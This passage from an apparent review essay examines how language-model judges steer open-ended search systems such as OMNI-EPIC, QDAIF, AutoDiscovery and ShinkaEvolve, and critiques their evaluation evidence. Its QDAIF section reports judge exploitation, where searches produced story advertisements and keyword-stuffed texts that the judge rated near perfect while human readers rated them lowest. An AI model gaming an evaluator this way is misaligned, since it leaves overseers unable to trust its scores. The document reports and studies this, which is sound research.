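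Cell coverage is a useful second check because it relies on an embedding model, which doesn't judge whether tasks are interesting. If the archive contained near-copies that the judge had wrongly approved, they would tend to share cells, and the number of filled cells would stay low. The check isn't fully independent, though, because the system uses the same embedding model to find the archived tasks that GPT-4o compares with each new one. GPT-4o is therefore most likely to catch the near-copies that the embedding model rates as similar.

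The larger problem is that cell coverage measures differences in text. Pushing bricks around a building site and pushing plates around a restaurant could fall in different cells even if they required the same movements. Two obstacle courses could share a cell even if only one needed a particular skill. Impossible tasks also count fully toward coverage, and so do pointless ones, as they did in the older novelty formulas.

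Wang and colleagues had already developed a way to measure novelty by what agents do, without a judge or an embedding. They run every agent in the new environment and rank the results. An environment is novel if the agents rank differently in it than in earlier environments. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may come first on a course full of stumps. Before ranking, the program clips very low and very high scores, since differences among agents that all fail or all succeed easily aren't informative.

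The ranks become numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. If agents A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, the result is (0.5, 0, −0.5). A second course that gives the same order is at distance 0, however different it looks. A course that reverses the order gives (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which is √2 (about 1.41) away. These distances go into the novelty-search formula, with k set to 5.

A measure like this could have tested OMNI-EPIC's judge, because each run that trained agents produced a set of specialists for the same robot. If those agents ranked in the same order on the brick task and the plate task, calling both tasks interesting would look doubtful. The method requires running many agents in every environment and doesn't measure whether a new skill is worth having, but it would show whether a task with a new description also posed a new challenge.

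### Familiar tasks and longer runs

The models behind OMNI-EPIC were trained on a great deal of material about games and robots, so they may have reproduced environments from it. Faldor and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but argue that such environments would still be useful. They also searched online for the generated environments and didn't find them.

The first reply is fair if the aim is to train robots, since an agent can learn from a borrowed obstacle course. It helps less if the aim is endless invention, because borrowed ideas eventually run out. The online search rules out simple copying but not the recombination of familiar ideas, which seems the more likely source of tasks such as dodgeball and table service. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* likewise reports that its agent's tasks followed the statistical patterns of the model's training.

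Their third reply is a hypothesis that they expect to hold in longer runs: the system could generate environments endlessly, because a growing archive would lead the models beyond what people have written. The experiments don't test this. The runs with training covered only about 25 tasks each, and the longest run assumed success without training. They also mention that the generator could get stuck alternating between kinds of task that the second judge keeps rejecting, although they think this is unlikely.

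The share of tasks that agents learned fell as the runs went on. The researchers take this to mean that the tasks were getting harder, but faulty code or impossible tasks would also lower the share. The gap between experienced agents and agents trained from scratch widened over the same period, which supports the researchers' reading because the gap should widen if later tasks build on earlier skills.

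### Evolving models and tasks together

Later systems also use model-written tasks, but for different purposes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses them to improve an agent at one fixed game, Craftax, an extended version of Crafter. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) presents AC/DC, a system that evolves a population of small language models alongside the questions that test them.

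It creates new models by blending the weights of two existing ones, sometimes with random changes. A larger model, called the scientist, writes the tasks. Each task has a question, an answer and a Python function that scores responses. The scientist makes an existing task harder, easier or just different, depending on how many of the current models can solve it. Selection favours models that score well or solve tasks that higher-scoring models fail.

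In this loop, a language-model judge compares each new task with the three most similar ones in the archive to decide whether it is novel enough, and reads samples of each new model's output to remove models that produce gibberish. The system makes its other decisions by running code. The scientist tries to solve its own task, and the program runs the scoring function to expose errors. The scoring functions then determine which models pass, and the system removes any task that no model can solve. As in OMNI-EPIC, a model wrote those functions, so they could still reward wrong answers if the answer key is wrong.

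The final measurement is much less circular than ANNECS-OMNI. Dai and colleagues tested the evolved models on eight benchmarks written by other researchers and not used in the evolution. A judge model graded the responses on four of the benchmarks, but it compared each response with a known answer, which is a much narrower task than deciding what is interesting.

Their main measure is coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. If one model solves questions 1 and 2 out of four and another solves 2 and 3, their coverage is 75%. The table gives average coverage on the eight benchmarks, in percent:

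| Starting model | Eight evolved models, one try each | One standard model, eight tries | One much larger model, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 70.2 | 71.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0 | 74.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.8 | 77.3 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | 60.4 | 53.3 | 47.7 |

The evolved groups beat the much larger models by 9 to 13 points, but they had eight tries at each question. Giving one ordinary small model eight tries closes most of that gap for the three Qwen families, and in one case does better than evolution. Only the DeepSeek group shows a large gain from having different models. Coverage also assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among the eight. When another model had to pick one, the evolved groups averaged slightly below the larger models.

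The experiments also give a rough idea of how much each of the judge's two filters helped. Removing the gibberish filter lowered coverage by 2.46 points for groups of three models and by 1.18 points for groups of eight. Removing the novelty filter lowered it by only about 0.4 to 1.2 points. On these benchmarks, recognizing broken models therefore mattered more than recognizing new ideas. But the benchmarks cover standard subjects such as mathematics and programming, so they may not reward unusual tasks.

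Three expert reviewers also examined 47 of the generated tasks. They rated 97.8% as correct and 68.9% as different in kind from standard benchmark questions, but only 37.8% as creative. Of 49 real benchmark questions, they rated 10.2% as different in kind and 6.1% as creative. Dai and colleagues note that the scientist never changes during a run, which limits what the system can explore. Their experiments stopped after 50 generations.

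## Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback: a model rates both merit and kind

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applies MAP-Elites to creative writing. OMNI and its successors could test a candidate by running something, such as a game, a simulator or a scoring function, but there is no such test for a poem or a short story. The paper's method, QDAIF, therefore has a language model rate each text's merit and choose its place on the grid.

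One of their tasks was to write short stories about a spy and a politician, ranging from horror to romance. The search starts from three hand-written examples and repeats these steps:

1. The program puts three stories from the grid into a prompt, and a language model writes another in the same vein.
2. A second, larger model rates the new story's quality and places it on the scale from horror to romance.
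3. The program keeps or discards the story by the usual MAP-Elites rule, with the quality rating as the measure of performance.

### Reading a rating from answer probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and QDAIF calculates ratings from these probabilities. To rate quality, it prompts the model to answer whether the text is a high-quality story about a spy and a politician. The rating, from 0 to 1, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, the rating is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. The genre rating works the same way, with "horror" and "romance" as the two answers.

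These ratings don't rise evenly with the attribute. In another task, writing opinions about eating vegetables, the researchers first divided the range from negative to positive into 20 equal cells. Most texts landed near the two ends, and a middle cell stayed empty. They then made the cells very uneven, with one covering 0.2 to 0.5 and the last covering only 0.995 to 1. Uneven cells worked better for opinions, but equal cells scored higher for story genre. A model can rate an attribute without a formula, but someone still has to decide how large a difference in the rating makes a different kind of text.

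The procedure for poetry was simpler. GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10 and chose which of five genres and which of five tones fit it best.

### The grid score

The standard measure of success, the QD score, is the sum of the best rating in each cell. Empty cells count as zero. A small poetry grid might look like this:

| | Happy | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 7 | 9 |
| Sonnet | 8 | empty |
| Limerick | empty | 6 |

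The score is 7 + 9 + 8 + 6 = 30, out of a possible 60. A new dark haiku rated 8 would change nothing, because that cell already holds a 9. A happy haiku rated 9 would add 2 points, and a dark sonnet rated 5 would add 5. Filling an empty cell with a mediocre poem can therefore raise the score more than improving a good poem.

The poetry grid in the experiment had 25 cells and a maximum score of 250. After 200 poems, QDAIF averaged 130. Rewriting the same starting poem every time scored 99, and asking GPT-4 for an award-winning poem scored 76. But that last prompt didn't mention variety, whereas QDAIF's prompt specified a different genre and tone each time. Even so, QDAIF left some cells empty, including limerick cells.

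The researchers then tried naming a randomly chosen genre and tone in each request. Without any evolution, this did about as well as a version of QDAIF given the same guidance, although QDAIF had done better with an earlier version of GPT-4. If the kinds are known in advance and the model can write all of them, asking for each in turn may be enough. Evolution still lets a poem inherit images from its parent, which may matter to a writer who wants variations on a draft.

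Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback compares its method, QDAIF, with four other ways of prompting the same generator to write opinions and stories. Two reused the three hand-written examples, in fixed or shuffled order. The third drew its examples from everything written so far, and the fourth from the 100 highest-rated texts. Over five runs, QDAIF's grid scores were significantly higher than those of all four. On a grid of 100 cells that combined genre with happy or tragic endings, it averaged about 84 out of 100. The fourth method, which selected for quality alone, did no better than reusing the hand-written examples, and its later texts converged on similar phrases.

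The model that steered the search also produced these scores, which is the same circularity as in ANNECS-OMNI.

### What human readers thought

Bradley and colleagues checked the model's ratings with six annotators, who were co-authors and selected colleagues. The annotators read 140 texts without knowing which method had produced them. Each text had two readers, who rated it from 1 to 5 and labelled its kind, for example as horror, romance or neither.

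The model's label matched an individual annotator's 73% of the time, as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. When both annotators chose the same label, the model matched it 82% of the time, and 95% of the time when that label wasn't neutral. By this test, the model sorted texts into three broad categories about as well as another reader would. The test doesn't show whether people could tell apart neighbouring cells among the 20.

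The annotators' ratings also gave each method a human version of the grid score. It adds up the average rating for each of the three labels a reader found, then divides by 15. A set with average ratings of 4, 3 and 5 for its three kinds would score 12/15, or 0.8. These are the averages over three tasks:

| Method | Human grid score | Human quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Same examples, fixed order | 0.767 | 4.13 |
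| Same examples, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Highest-rated texts as examples | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| All earlier texts as examples | 0.606 | 3.30 |

QDAIF's clear lead over the fixed prompt almost disappears on the human grid score, and people preferred the fixed prompt's texts. Each row covers only 15 texts, so small gaps mean little. The score was 0.071 lower when the examples were merely shuffled, a difference many times QDAIF's lead of 0.005. The human score is also too coarse to reflect that QDAIF fills more of the 20 cells, because annotators saw only five texts from each run. The study gives much stronger evidence for the model's labels of kind than for the claim that the search produces better collections.

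### High ratings for bad texts

Human and model ratings of quality rose together over most of the range, but not at the top. Among texts that the model rated between 0.995 and 1, a higher rating no longer meant that people liked the text more. Bradley and colleagues suspect judge exploitation, where a search raises a judge's score without raising the quality it is meant to track. (They call it "reward hacking".)

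The clearest cases came from runs that started without the hand-written examples. One such run produced advertisements for stories instead of stories. A typical one described a story about a wealthy politician and a spook, then added, "It has a lot of suspense and is well written." The model rated it 0.998, and both annotators gave it 1 out of 5. Other texts were book titles with a short description, although the judge's instructions listed titles as a fault. The model's grid scores for these runs were similar to those for the ordinary runs, but the human grid score fell from 0.772 to 0.383.

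The researchers saw the problem even more often when they replaced the judge with an embedding model, which scored opinions by their similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The search found "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", which scored above 0.92 but got the lowest possible human rating.

Ordinary QDAIF runs also produced texts that the model rated highly and people rated poorly. The highest-rated text in one set, at 0.999, repeated a sentence about preferring vegetables to meat at a restaurant, and people gave it 2.5. The "quality" prompt for opinions was at fault as well as the judge, because it tested only whether a text was on topic, and this text was. The story prompt included good flow and an interesting plot among its criteria, so the high ratings for advertisements were the judge's mistakes.

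### Attributes that nobody named

The grid preserves variety only in the attributes a person has chosen. Two stories that differ only in other ways compete for the same cell, and the search keeps just one of them.

One grid of stories, arranged from tragic to happy endings, illustrates this. In three of the five stories that annotators read, a rich politician hires a spy to steal something, the spy does the job well, and the politician's own son recognizes him. The spy is then executed, charged with treason or allowed to escape. The five stories received a human grid score of 0.933, the highest for that task. The annotators had judged variety only by the ending, so their score didn't reflect the repetition either.

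A badly chosen attribute can also distort the texts. When the researchers asked for stories ranging from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, QDAIF scored 19.6 out of 20, but many of the stories neglected whichever character wasn't the hero and so lost the relationship between the two.

Results can still vary along an attribute that nobody named. In a programming test, the task was to sort a list without Python's built-in functions, and the named attributes were readability and the type of efficiency. Of QDAIF's 100 programs, 53 used something other than bubble sort, the most common method, compared with 5 of 100 when GPT-4 wrote each program from scratch. The rewriting prompt probably explains much of the difference, because it asked for a different approach each time. Despite the added variety, QDAIF's grid score was only slightly higher, at 47 against 43 out of 90.

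Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to propose new attributes during a search. They tested part of this idea by adding a second attribute halfway through, and the final score approached the score of a search that used both from the start. But they supplied the second attribute themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would have proposed it.

Later systems give the model this job. In *EliteReplay* (2026), a model describes solutions already known to be correct and builds a list of approaches from them. The model is instructed to ignore wording and formatting, which would otherwise be an easy source of false variety. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) warns that it is easy to find an attribute that seems relevant but harder to find one that both drives exploration and produces variety useful for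 the task.

### QD-Rec: judging novelty without a grid

A search can also work without named attributes. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) applies this idea to recommendations, where the items are fixed but the reasons for choosing them can vary. Each candidate pairs an item with a reason, such as a company that Disney might buy and an argument for buying it.

For each item, an algorithm adds an estimate of how well it will score, drawn at random from a plausible range, to its distance from the nearest item in the archive, then picks the item with the highest total. An item with an estimate of 0.3 and a distance of 0.5 beats one with 0.6 and 0.1. A language model then writes the reason for recommending the item, with three archived recommendations as examples, and the item and reason together receive a quality score.

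A language-model judge decides whether to keep the pair by comparing it with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the judge considers the pair novel, the pair enters the archive regardless of its score. Otherwise, the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour, without being told which is new, and the pair enters only if it wins.

Ishida and colleagues tested two reduced versions. The first picks items at random and writes reasons without examples. The second adds the examples, and the full system also adds the item-picking algorithm. GPT-5.6 scored most tasks from 0 to 10, but for books they used the star ratings, from 1 to 5, that real readers had already given. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the reasons, the average quality of the final archives was:

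| Task | Scored by | Random items, no examples | Random items, with examples | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies for Disney | Model | 2.40 | 2.51 | 2.91 |
| Companies for JPMorgan | Model | 2.88 | 2.54 | 3.04 |
| Papers for an open-endedness researcher | Model | 4.96 | 5.26 | 5.32 |
| Papers for a start-up researcher | Model | 6.21 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| Customers for a 3D printer | Model | 6.81 | 6.73 | 7.05 |
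| Customers for online courses | Model | 6.47 | 6.70 | 6.89 |
| Books for a young-adult reader | Person | 4.17 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Books for a picture-book reader | Person | 4.19 | 4.17 | 4.12 |

Examples alone had mixed effects. Choosing items by their expected scores helped in five of the six tasks that the model scored and made no difference in the sixth. With human ratings, neither addition helped.

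The book test can't show that the system had merely learned the judge's taste. A star rating applies to the book, so a better reason can't raise it, and the test doesn't measure whether people would prefer the full system's reasons. There was also little room to choose better books, because each run tried 1,000 different books and the young-adult reader had rated only 1,117.

Without a grid, the system can keep an entry that differs in a way nobody anticipated, but it has no list of the kinds still missing. The full system's archives in the table's model-scored tasks ranged from 82 to 789 entries, depending on how readily the judge accepted entries as new. The archives kept growing after about the first 100 attempts, but their average spread, measured with embeddings, changed little. Ishida and colleagues think the later entries were distinct reasons within territory already covered. They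 could also be minor variants that the judge wrongly accepted, and the spread measure can't distinguish the two. In practice, the full system also never kept two reasons for the same item, because its distance bonus favours items it hasn't used.

The researchers do give an example of a stepping stone. An argument that JPMorgan should buy Southwest Airlines scored only 1 out of 10, but it led to an argument for buying Liberty TripAdvisor, a travel company, that scored 5. Without examples, the model had written an argument against buying Liberty TripAdvisor that scored 1. The judge's instructions require a low score for any argument against a purchase, even an accurate one, so part of the gain came from arguing in favour.

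## AutoDiscovery: measuring a model's surprise instead of asking for its opinion

In the systems described so far, a language model gives its opinion on whether a candidate is interesting, novel or good. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoDiscovery* that a model that imitates scientists' judgment can't be a reliable guide, because even scientists often disagree about which hypotheses are interesting. Their system tests each hypothesis on data and measures how far the result moves a model's belief in it, which is known as Bayesian surprise. They chose this measure partly because earlier work had found that improbable research tends to have more impact.

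The user supplies a dataset, a description of it and a limit on how many hypotheses to test, but no research question. Every experiment is a statistical analysis of that dataset.

### Turning answers into a measure of surprise

Several language-model agents share the work on each hypothesis:

1. One agent plans an analysis and another predicts its outcome. The prediction is the hypothesis.
2. A third agent writes Python code for the analysis, and the program runs it. The agent gets up to six attempts to make the code work.
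3. Other agents interpret the output and check that the analysis followed the plan.
4. The program prompts a model to say whether the hypothesis is true or false, 30 times without the results and 30 times with them. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

Let n be the number of answers in each round, and let k₀ and k₁ be the number of "true" answers before and after the model receives the results. The program represents the model's belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities, from 0 to 1, that the data support the hypothesis:

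before: Beta(1 + k₀, 1 + n − k₀)

after: Beta(1 + k₀ + k₁, 1 + (n − k₀) + (n − k₁))

The first number in each pair counts "true" answers and the second counts "false" ones, with 1 added to each so that the curve is flat when there are no answers yet. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they separate:

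surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln(after(θ) / before(θ)) dθ

A result counts as surprising only if the mean also reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model changes its leaning.

Here is an example with invented counts. The hypothesis is that people who save more money have a lower body-mass index. The model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the analysis and 3 times out of 30 after it. The first curve is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78, and the second is Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45. The divergence is about 7.6 and the mean has crossed 0.5, so the result counts as surprising. If the model had answered "true" 10 times after the analysis, the second mean would be 0.56 and the result wouldn't count.

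The second curve includes the first round of answers because new evidence tends to override the model's earlier belief. In one check, the model's average belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. It fell to 0.51 after the model received 25 statements for the claim and 25 against. Pooling both rounds gave 0.74, which preserves some of the initial confidence.

With pooling, the 0.5 rule counts a fall from 16 "true" answers to 13 as surprising, although random variation could easily produce it. It doesn't count a fall from 30 to 1, because the pooled mean is still 0.52. The original search also gave every surprising result a reward of 1, regardless of the size of the divergence.

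In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues changed these rules. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans moderately toward "true" will give that answer nearly every time if it has only two options. The reward now depends on how far the mean moves. *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where many of the researchers work, gives a real example from breast-cancer data. The hypothesis was that mutations in the gene TP53 are rarer than chance would predict among patients with PIK3CA mutations, and the result moved the mean from 0.50 to 0.82.

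### Searching a tree of hypotheses

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. Each new hypothesis branches from an earlier one, and the prompt that produces it includes all the experiments on the path back to the root. The program chooses where to add the next one by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It gives each branch this score:

score = surprises in branch / visits to branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits to branch)

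The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, and the second favours branches the program has seldom tried. The constant C sets the balance between them. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 15 visits. A branch with 6 surprises in 10 visits scores 1.34, and one with 1 surprise in 4 visits scores 1.41. The program picks the second branch, although a smaller share of its visits produced surprises.

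The researchers tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. They compared it with four simpler searches that used the same agents and the same reward:

- proposing every hypothesis from scratch
- always continuing from the latest hypothesis
- always continuing from the most rewarding one
- keeping the best eight hypotheses at each level of the tree

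With GPT-4o, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more distinct surprises than these alternatives and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. But with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, always following the most rewarding hypothesis worked just as well.

This comparison tests the search method but can't show whether the surprises are valuable, because every method optimized for the same reward that the researchers then counted. The reward's contribution is also unclear. Methods that found more surprises also tended to produce more distinct hypotheses, so AutoDiscovery may have done better largely because it produced fewer duplicates.

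The researchers also wrote a program that ran simple, ready-made analyses on up to a million subsets of a dataset, without a language model to propose them. A model then put the results into words and removed duplicates, which left an average of 109 distinct surprises. The analyses took less than ten minutes, whereas AutoDiscovery needs about 75 seconds for each hypothesis.

### Whether people shared the surprise

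For the human study, the researchers ran the search with four different rewards. One was Bayesian surprise. For the other three, they prompted the model to say directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each hypothesis, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Reward | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
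| Model's opinion of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's opinion of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's opinion of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is good evidence for measuring surprise instead of asking about it. The model's stated opinion was a very poor guide to what would surprise people. But Bayesian surprise has an advantage in this comparison because it selects hypotheses whose results contradicted the model's expectations, and people who share those expectations will tend to be wrong about the same hypotheses.

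Agarwal and colleagues overstate the raters' expertise by calling them domain experts. They recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific subject through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and asked how familiar they were with each dataset. A typical participant rated 20 hypotheses in about 20 minutes. The average surprise rating was 0.64 among those with low familiarity, 0.66 among those with medium familiarity and 0.62 among those with high familiarity. An overall average can't exceed all three, so the researchers must have calculated the headline figure of 0.67 in some other way.

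Bayesian surprise made no difference to how interesting or useful people found the hypotheses. The researchers conclude that interestingness and usefulness are too vague to guide a search, but the ratings are equally consistent with surprising hypotheses being no more interesting than others. The survey also asked about hypotheses rather than results, so it doesn't show which findings people would have considered worth knowing.

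### Surprised by the same thing twice

The original AutoDiscovery compared each hypothesis with what the model believed before the search began. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, point out that a person who has learned something isn't surprised to learn it again. But AutoDiscovery could test a slight variation on an earlier finding and still receive the full reward. It removed duplicates only at the end of a run, after it had used its budget to test them.

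Their correction is to update the model's belief before each test. The program finds the 25 earlier hypotheses most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, along with the belief that resulted from testing each. A result then counts as surprising if

|mean after the test − updated mean before the test| ≥ 0.3

Suppose the model's original belief in a hypothesis is 0.2 and the test raises it to 0.7. Measured from the original belief, the shift is 0.5, which counts as a surprise. If earlier findings had already raised the belief to 0.6, the shift would be only 0.1 and the result wouldn't count. The researchers call the revised measure non-stationary surprise.

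On five datasets, with 200 hypotheses in each run, an average of 85 results were surprising under the old beliefs and about 53 under the updated ones. The researchers call the difference, about 37%, spurious surprises. This is a net figure, since 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. Still, the updated beliefs were closer overall to what the model believed after the tests, so the earlier findings helped predict later ones.

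People also found some of the surprises predictable. Experts in neuroscience and social science looked at 50 hypotheses per field, each with the five most similar earlier ones and their results. They agreed that the earlier findings were informative for 13 of the 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of the 32 in social science. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that the earlier findings implied the new ones.

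Rewarding non-stationary surprise did not improve the search by itself. After choosing a branch, the program still picked at random from the hypotheses waiting there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it picks:

- **Filtering:** the program drops a hypothesis if earlier findings have already moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2.
- **Diversity maximization:** among the rest, it picks the one least similar, on average, to its 25 nearest predecessors. This is close to the rule in novelty search, with distance measured between texts.
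- **Earlier removal of duplicates:** it discards near-copies during the search instead of afterwards.

With 500 hypotheses per run, these changes raised accumulated non-stationary surprise by an average of 30.62% across the five datasets, or about 41 more surprises per run. Compared with the original search plus the earlier removal of duplicates, the gain was about 13%, or 21 surprises. So roughly half the improvement came from no longer testing the same hypothesis twice.

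The measure also favours the new method, because the filter and the final count use the same model with the same 25 retrieved findings. The filter can discard real surprises. In the example above, the program would drop the hypothesis because earlier findings moved the belief from 0.2 to 0.6. If testing it would have lowered the belief to 0.1, the search would miss a result that contradicted its earlier findings. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look. This matters most when an early finding was a fluke, since the search would then avoid some of the tests that could show it was wrong.

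### Coding errors, weak data and chance

AutoDiscovery has a firmer basis than a judge that only reads hypotheses, because it runs code on actual data and the model's second round of answers takes the output into account. But a bug in the code can also produce an unexpected result. The system's main protections against this are that agents review each analysis and users can inspect the published code.

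Members of the team checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset and judged that 98.6% of the experiments were valid and 98.0% of the programs followed the plan. The remaining errors are probably concentrated among the surprising results, because a faulty analysis is more likely than a sound one to contradict a sensible expectation. An error rate of 2% would mean about ten faulty programs in a run of 500, and the search would tend to build on any that produced surprising results.

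Chance findings are a bigger problem. If 500 hypotheses were all false and each was tested at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 25 would pass by luck. Agarwal and colleagues describe no correction for the number of hypotheses tested in a run. Pooling the two rounds of answers gives some protection, since a hypothesis that the model strongly doubted needs many "true" answers afterwards to count as a surprise. But the model may well give those answers if a fluke looks convincing.

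The opposite error is also possible, because a small dataset can fail to support a true hypothesis. In the original experiments, most surprises were hypotheses that the model expected to be true but the data didn't support. One sample output reports an analysis of 80 brain donors and includes a warning from the statistics software about possible numerical problems. Finding no effect in that analysis is weak evidence that the effect is absent in people generally.

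Unrealistic data can mislead the system as well. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes a University of Washington course in which students tried AutoDiscovery on 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations. About half the hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. The students thought the artificial numbers misled the model because its expectations came from real reactors. With real reactor measurements, AutoDiscovery produced about 15 possible leads.

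### News to the model, or to the field?

Only the model's training protects the system against rediscovering known results. If the model has learned a published finding, it should show little surprise at the result. Agarwal and colleagues concede that a model's surprise is only a proxy for novelty to people, and suggest that later versions could take the scientific literature into account. The system also relies on one model's beliefs, so a result may count as surprising only because that model lacks knowledge that others have. Using a panel of models might reveal such cases.

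A study of breast cancer shows how hard it is to tell what is new. *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, by Majumder, Linak and colleagues, applies AutoDiscovery to records of 1,097 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied public dataset. The first run tested 100 hypotheses without expert guidance. The results raised the model's belief in 27, but the researchers judged none clinically useful.

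An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short comments on these hypotheses, and the team gave them to the system for a second run of 500. This time belief rose for 108 hypotheses, many of which reflected well-known biology. The researchers focused on the 13 with the largest increases and chose the third on the list. This hypothesis was that the genes for PD-1 and PD-L1, two proteins involved in immunotherapy, are more active in invasive lobular cancers than in ductal cancers, the more common type. The oncologist specialized in immunotherapy, so the comments may have steered the search toward this kind of finding.

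The result went against a common view that lobular cancers provoke little immune response, which had helped keep them out of several immunotherapy trials. But specialists had already published evidence against that view. *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) and *Higher Immune Response in ILC vs. IDC in ER+/HER2- BC* (2025) had both used the same atlas to compare lobular (ILC) with ductal (IDC) cancers. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies suggested the same pattern, and say their contribution is to extend it across subtypes and check it in tissue. The finding was therefore surprising to the model and perhaps to many clinicians, but much less so to researchers who study lobular cancer.

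The team did more to rule out chance than AutoDiscovery does by itself. Both genes were again more active in lobular cancers in a second group of 74 patients with lobular and 696 with ductal cancer. The differences were small, with medians of 5.54 against 5.48 for one gene and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other, and p-values just above 0.03. The 2018 study had used the same second group to check its own results. In the laboratory, the team found more immune cells carrying PD-1 in 12 lobular tumours than in 6 samples of healthy breast tissue. This supports the idea that lobular tumours attract immune cells, but it can't confirm the original hypothesis because the comparison didn't include ductal tumours.

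## Program search with novelty filters: do stepping stones help?

Programs are easier to score than poems because a computer can run them. If the task is to pack circles into a square, for example, the computer can run each candidate program and measure the packing exactly. Several systems therefore use a language model to write and rewrite programs and an exact scorer to measure their quality. In some of them, a language-model judge only decides whether a new program is different enough from earlier ones to keep. Researchers can switch this judge off and see whether the best score falls.

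### ShinkaEvolve's filter

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) built *ShinkaEvolve* at the company Sakana AI to find good programs in few attempts. One of its results was a record packing of 26 circles, which it found after about 150 programs. Each new program goes through these steps:

1. A language model receives a stored program and rewrites it.
2. The system compares an embedding of the new code with those of stored programs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
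3. If no stored program is more similar than a set threshold, the new one passes.
4. Otherwise, a judge reads the new program next to its closest match and decides whether they are meaningfully different. If they aren't, the system discards the new program and requests another.
5. The system runs the programs that pass and records their scores.

The judge's prompt treats renamed variables, formatting, comments and minor refactoring (tidying code without changing its logic) as trivial. A different algorithm or data structure counts as a real change.

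Suppose the threshold is 0.95. A copy with new variable names might have a similarity of 0.99, so it goes to the judge, which should reject it. A program that places the circles in a different order might score 0.97, and the judge could accept it. A program that scores 0.80 passes without going to the judge. The judge can therefore only accept programs that the similarity test alone would have rejected. If the embedding model gives a disguised copy a similarity below 0.95, that copy also passes without going to the judge.

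The researchers compared three versions on circle packing: no filter, the similarity test alone, and the similarity test with the judge. The similarity test improved the search, but the judge added little. The improvement is only weak evidence that stepping stones help, because the filter rejects programs before they are run and so may help just by avoiding tests of copies.

### What would count as evidence

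If the stepping-stone hypothesis holds for program search, a search that keeps weaker but different programs should end with a better program than one that always refines its best, given the same budget. The winning program's ancestors should also include programs that scored poorly when better ones were available.

Suppose the best program so far scores 80 and a very different one scores 60. A greedy search, which always builds on the best, ignores the second. If descendants of the second program reach 95, while repeated refinements of the first stall at 85, the second program was a stepping stone. A low-scoring ancestor isn't enough to show this, because early programs score lower than late ones in any search that improves.

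A system with an archive can also do better for reasons unrelated to diversity. It may have generated more programs, and the best of 200 attempts will usually beat the best of 20. Its prompts may also include the scores and errors of earlier attempts, which could help even if it stored only one program. To attribute a difference to diversity, a comparison has to match both the number of attempts and the feedback.

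### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known lineage evidence comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by the OMNI researcher Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues. Their coding agent rewrites its own code, tests each new version on software problems, and archives every version that can still edit code. It favours parents with high scores and few offspring, but it can choose any archived version.

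Over 80 iterations, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. A variant without the archive, which always built on its latest working version, improved much less.

That comparison shows the value of being able to return to earlier versions. A search that has to continue from its latest version builds on every bad change, so an archive would help even if it were only used to undo mistakes. A greedy search can also undo mistakes, by returning to its best version, so comparing an archive with greedy search is a stronger test of the stepping-stone hypothesis.

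The lineage of the best agent is more relevant because it included two dips, where a new version did worse than its parent but still had descendants that did better. A greedy search would have abandoned those versions. But the scores came from samples of problems, so a small dip could be noise. The search might also have reached 50% through other versions. The dips are therefore consistent with stepping stones but don't show that the search needed them.

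### How far repeated attempts go

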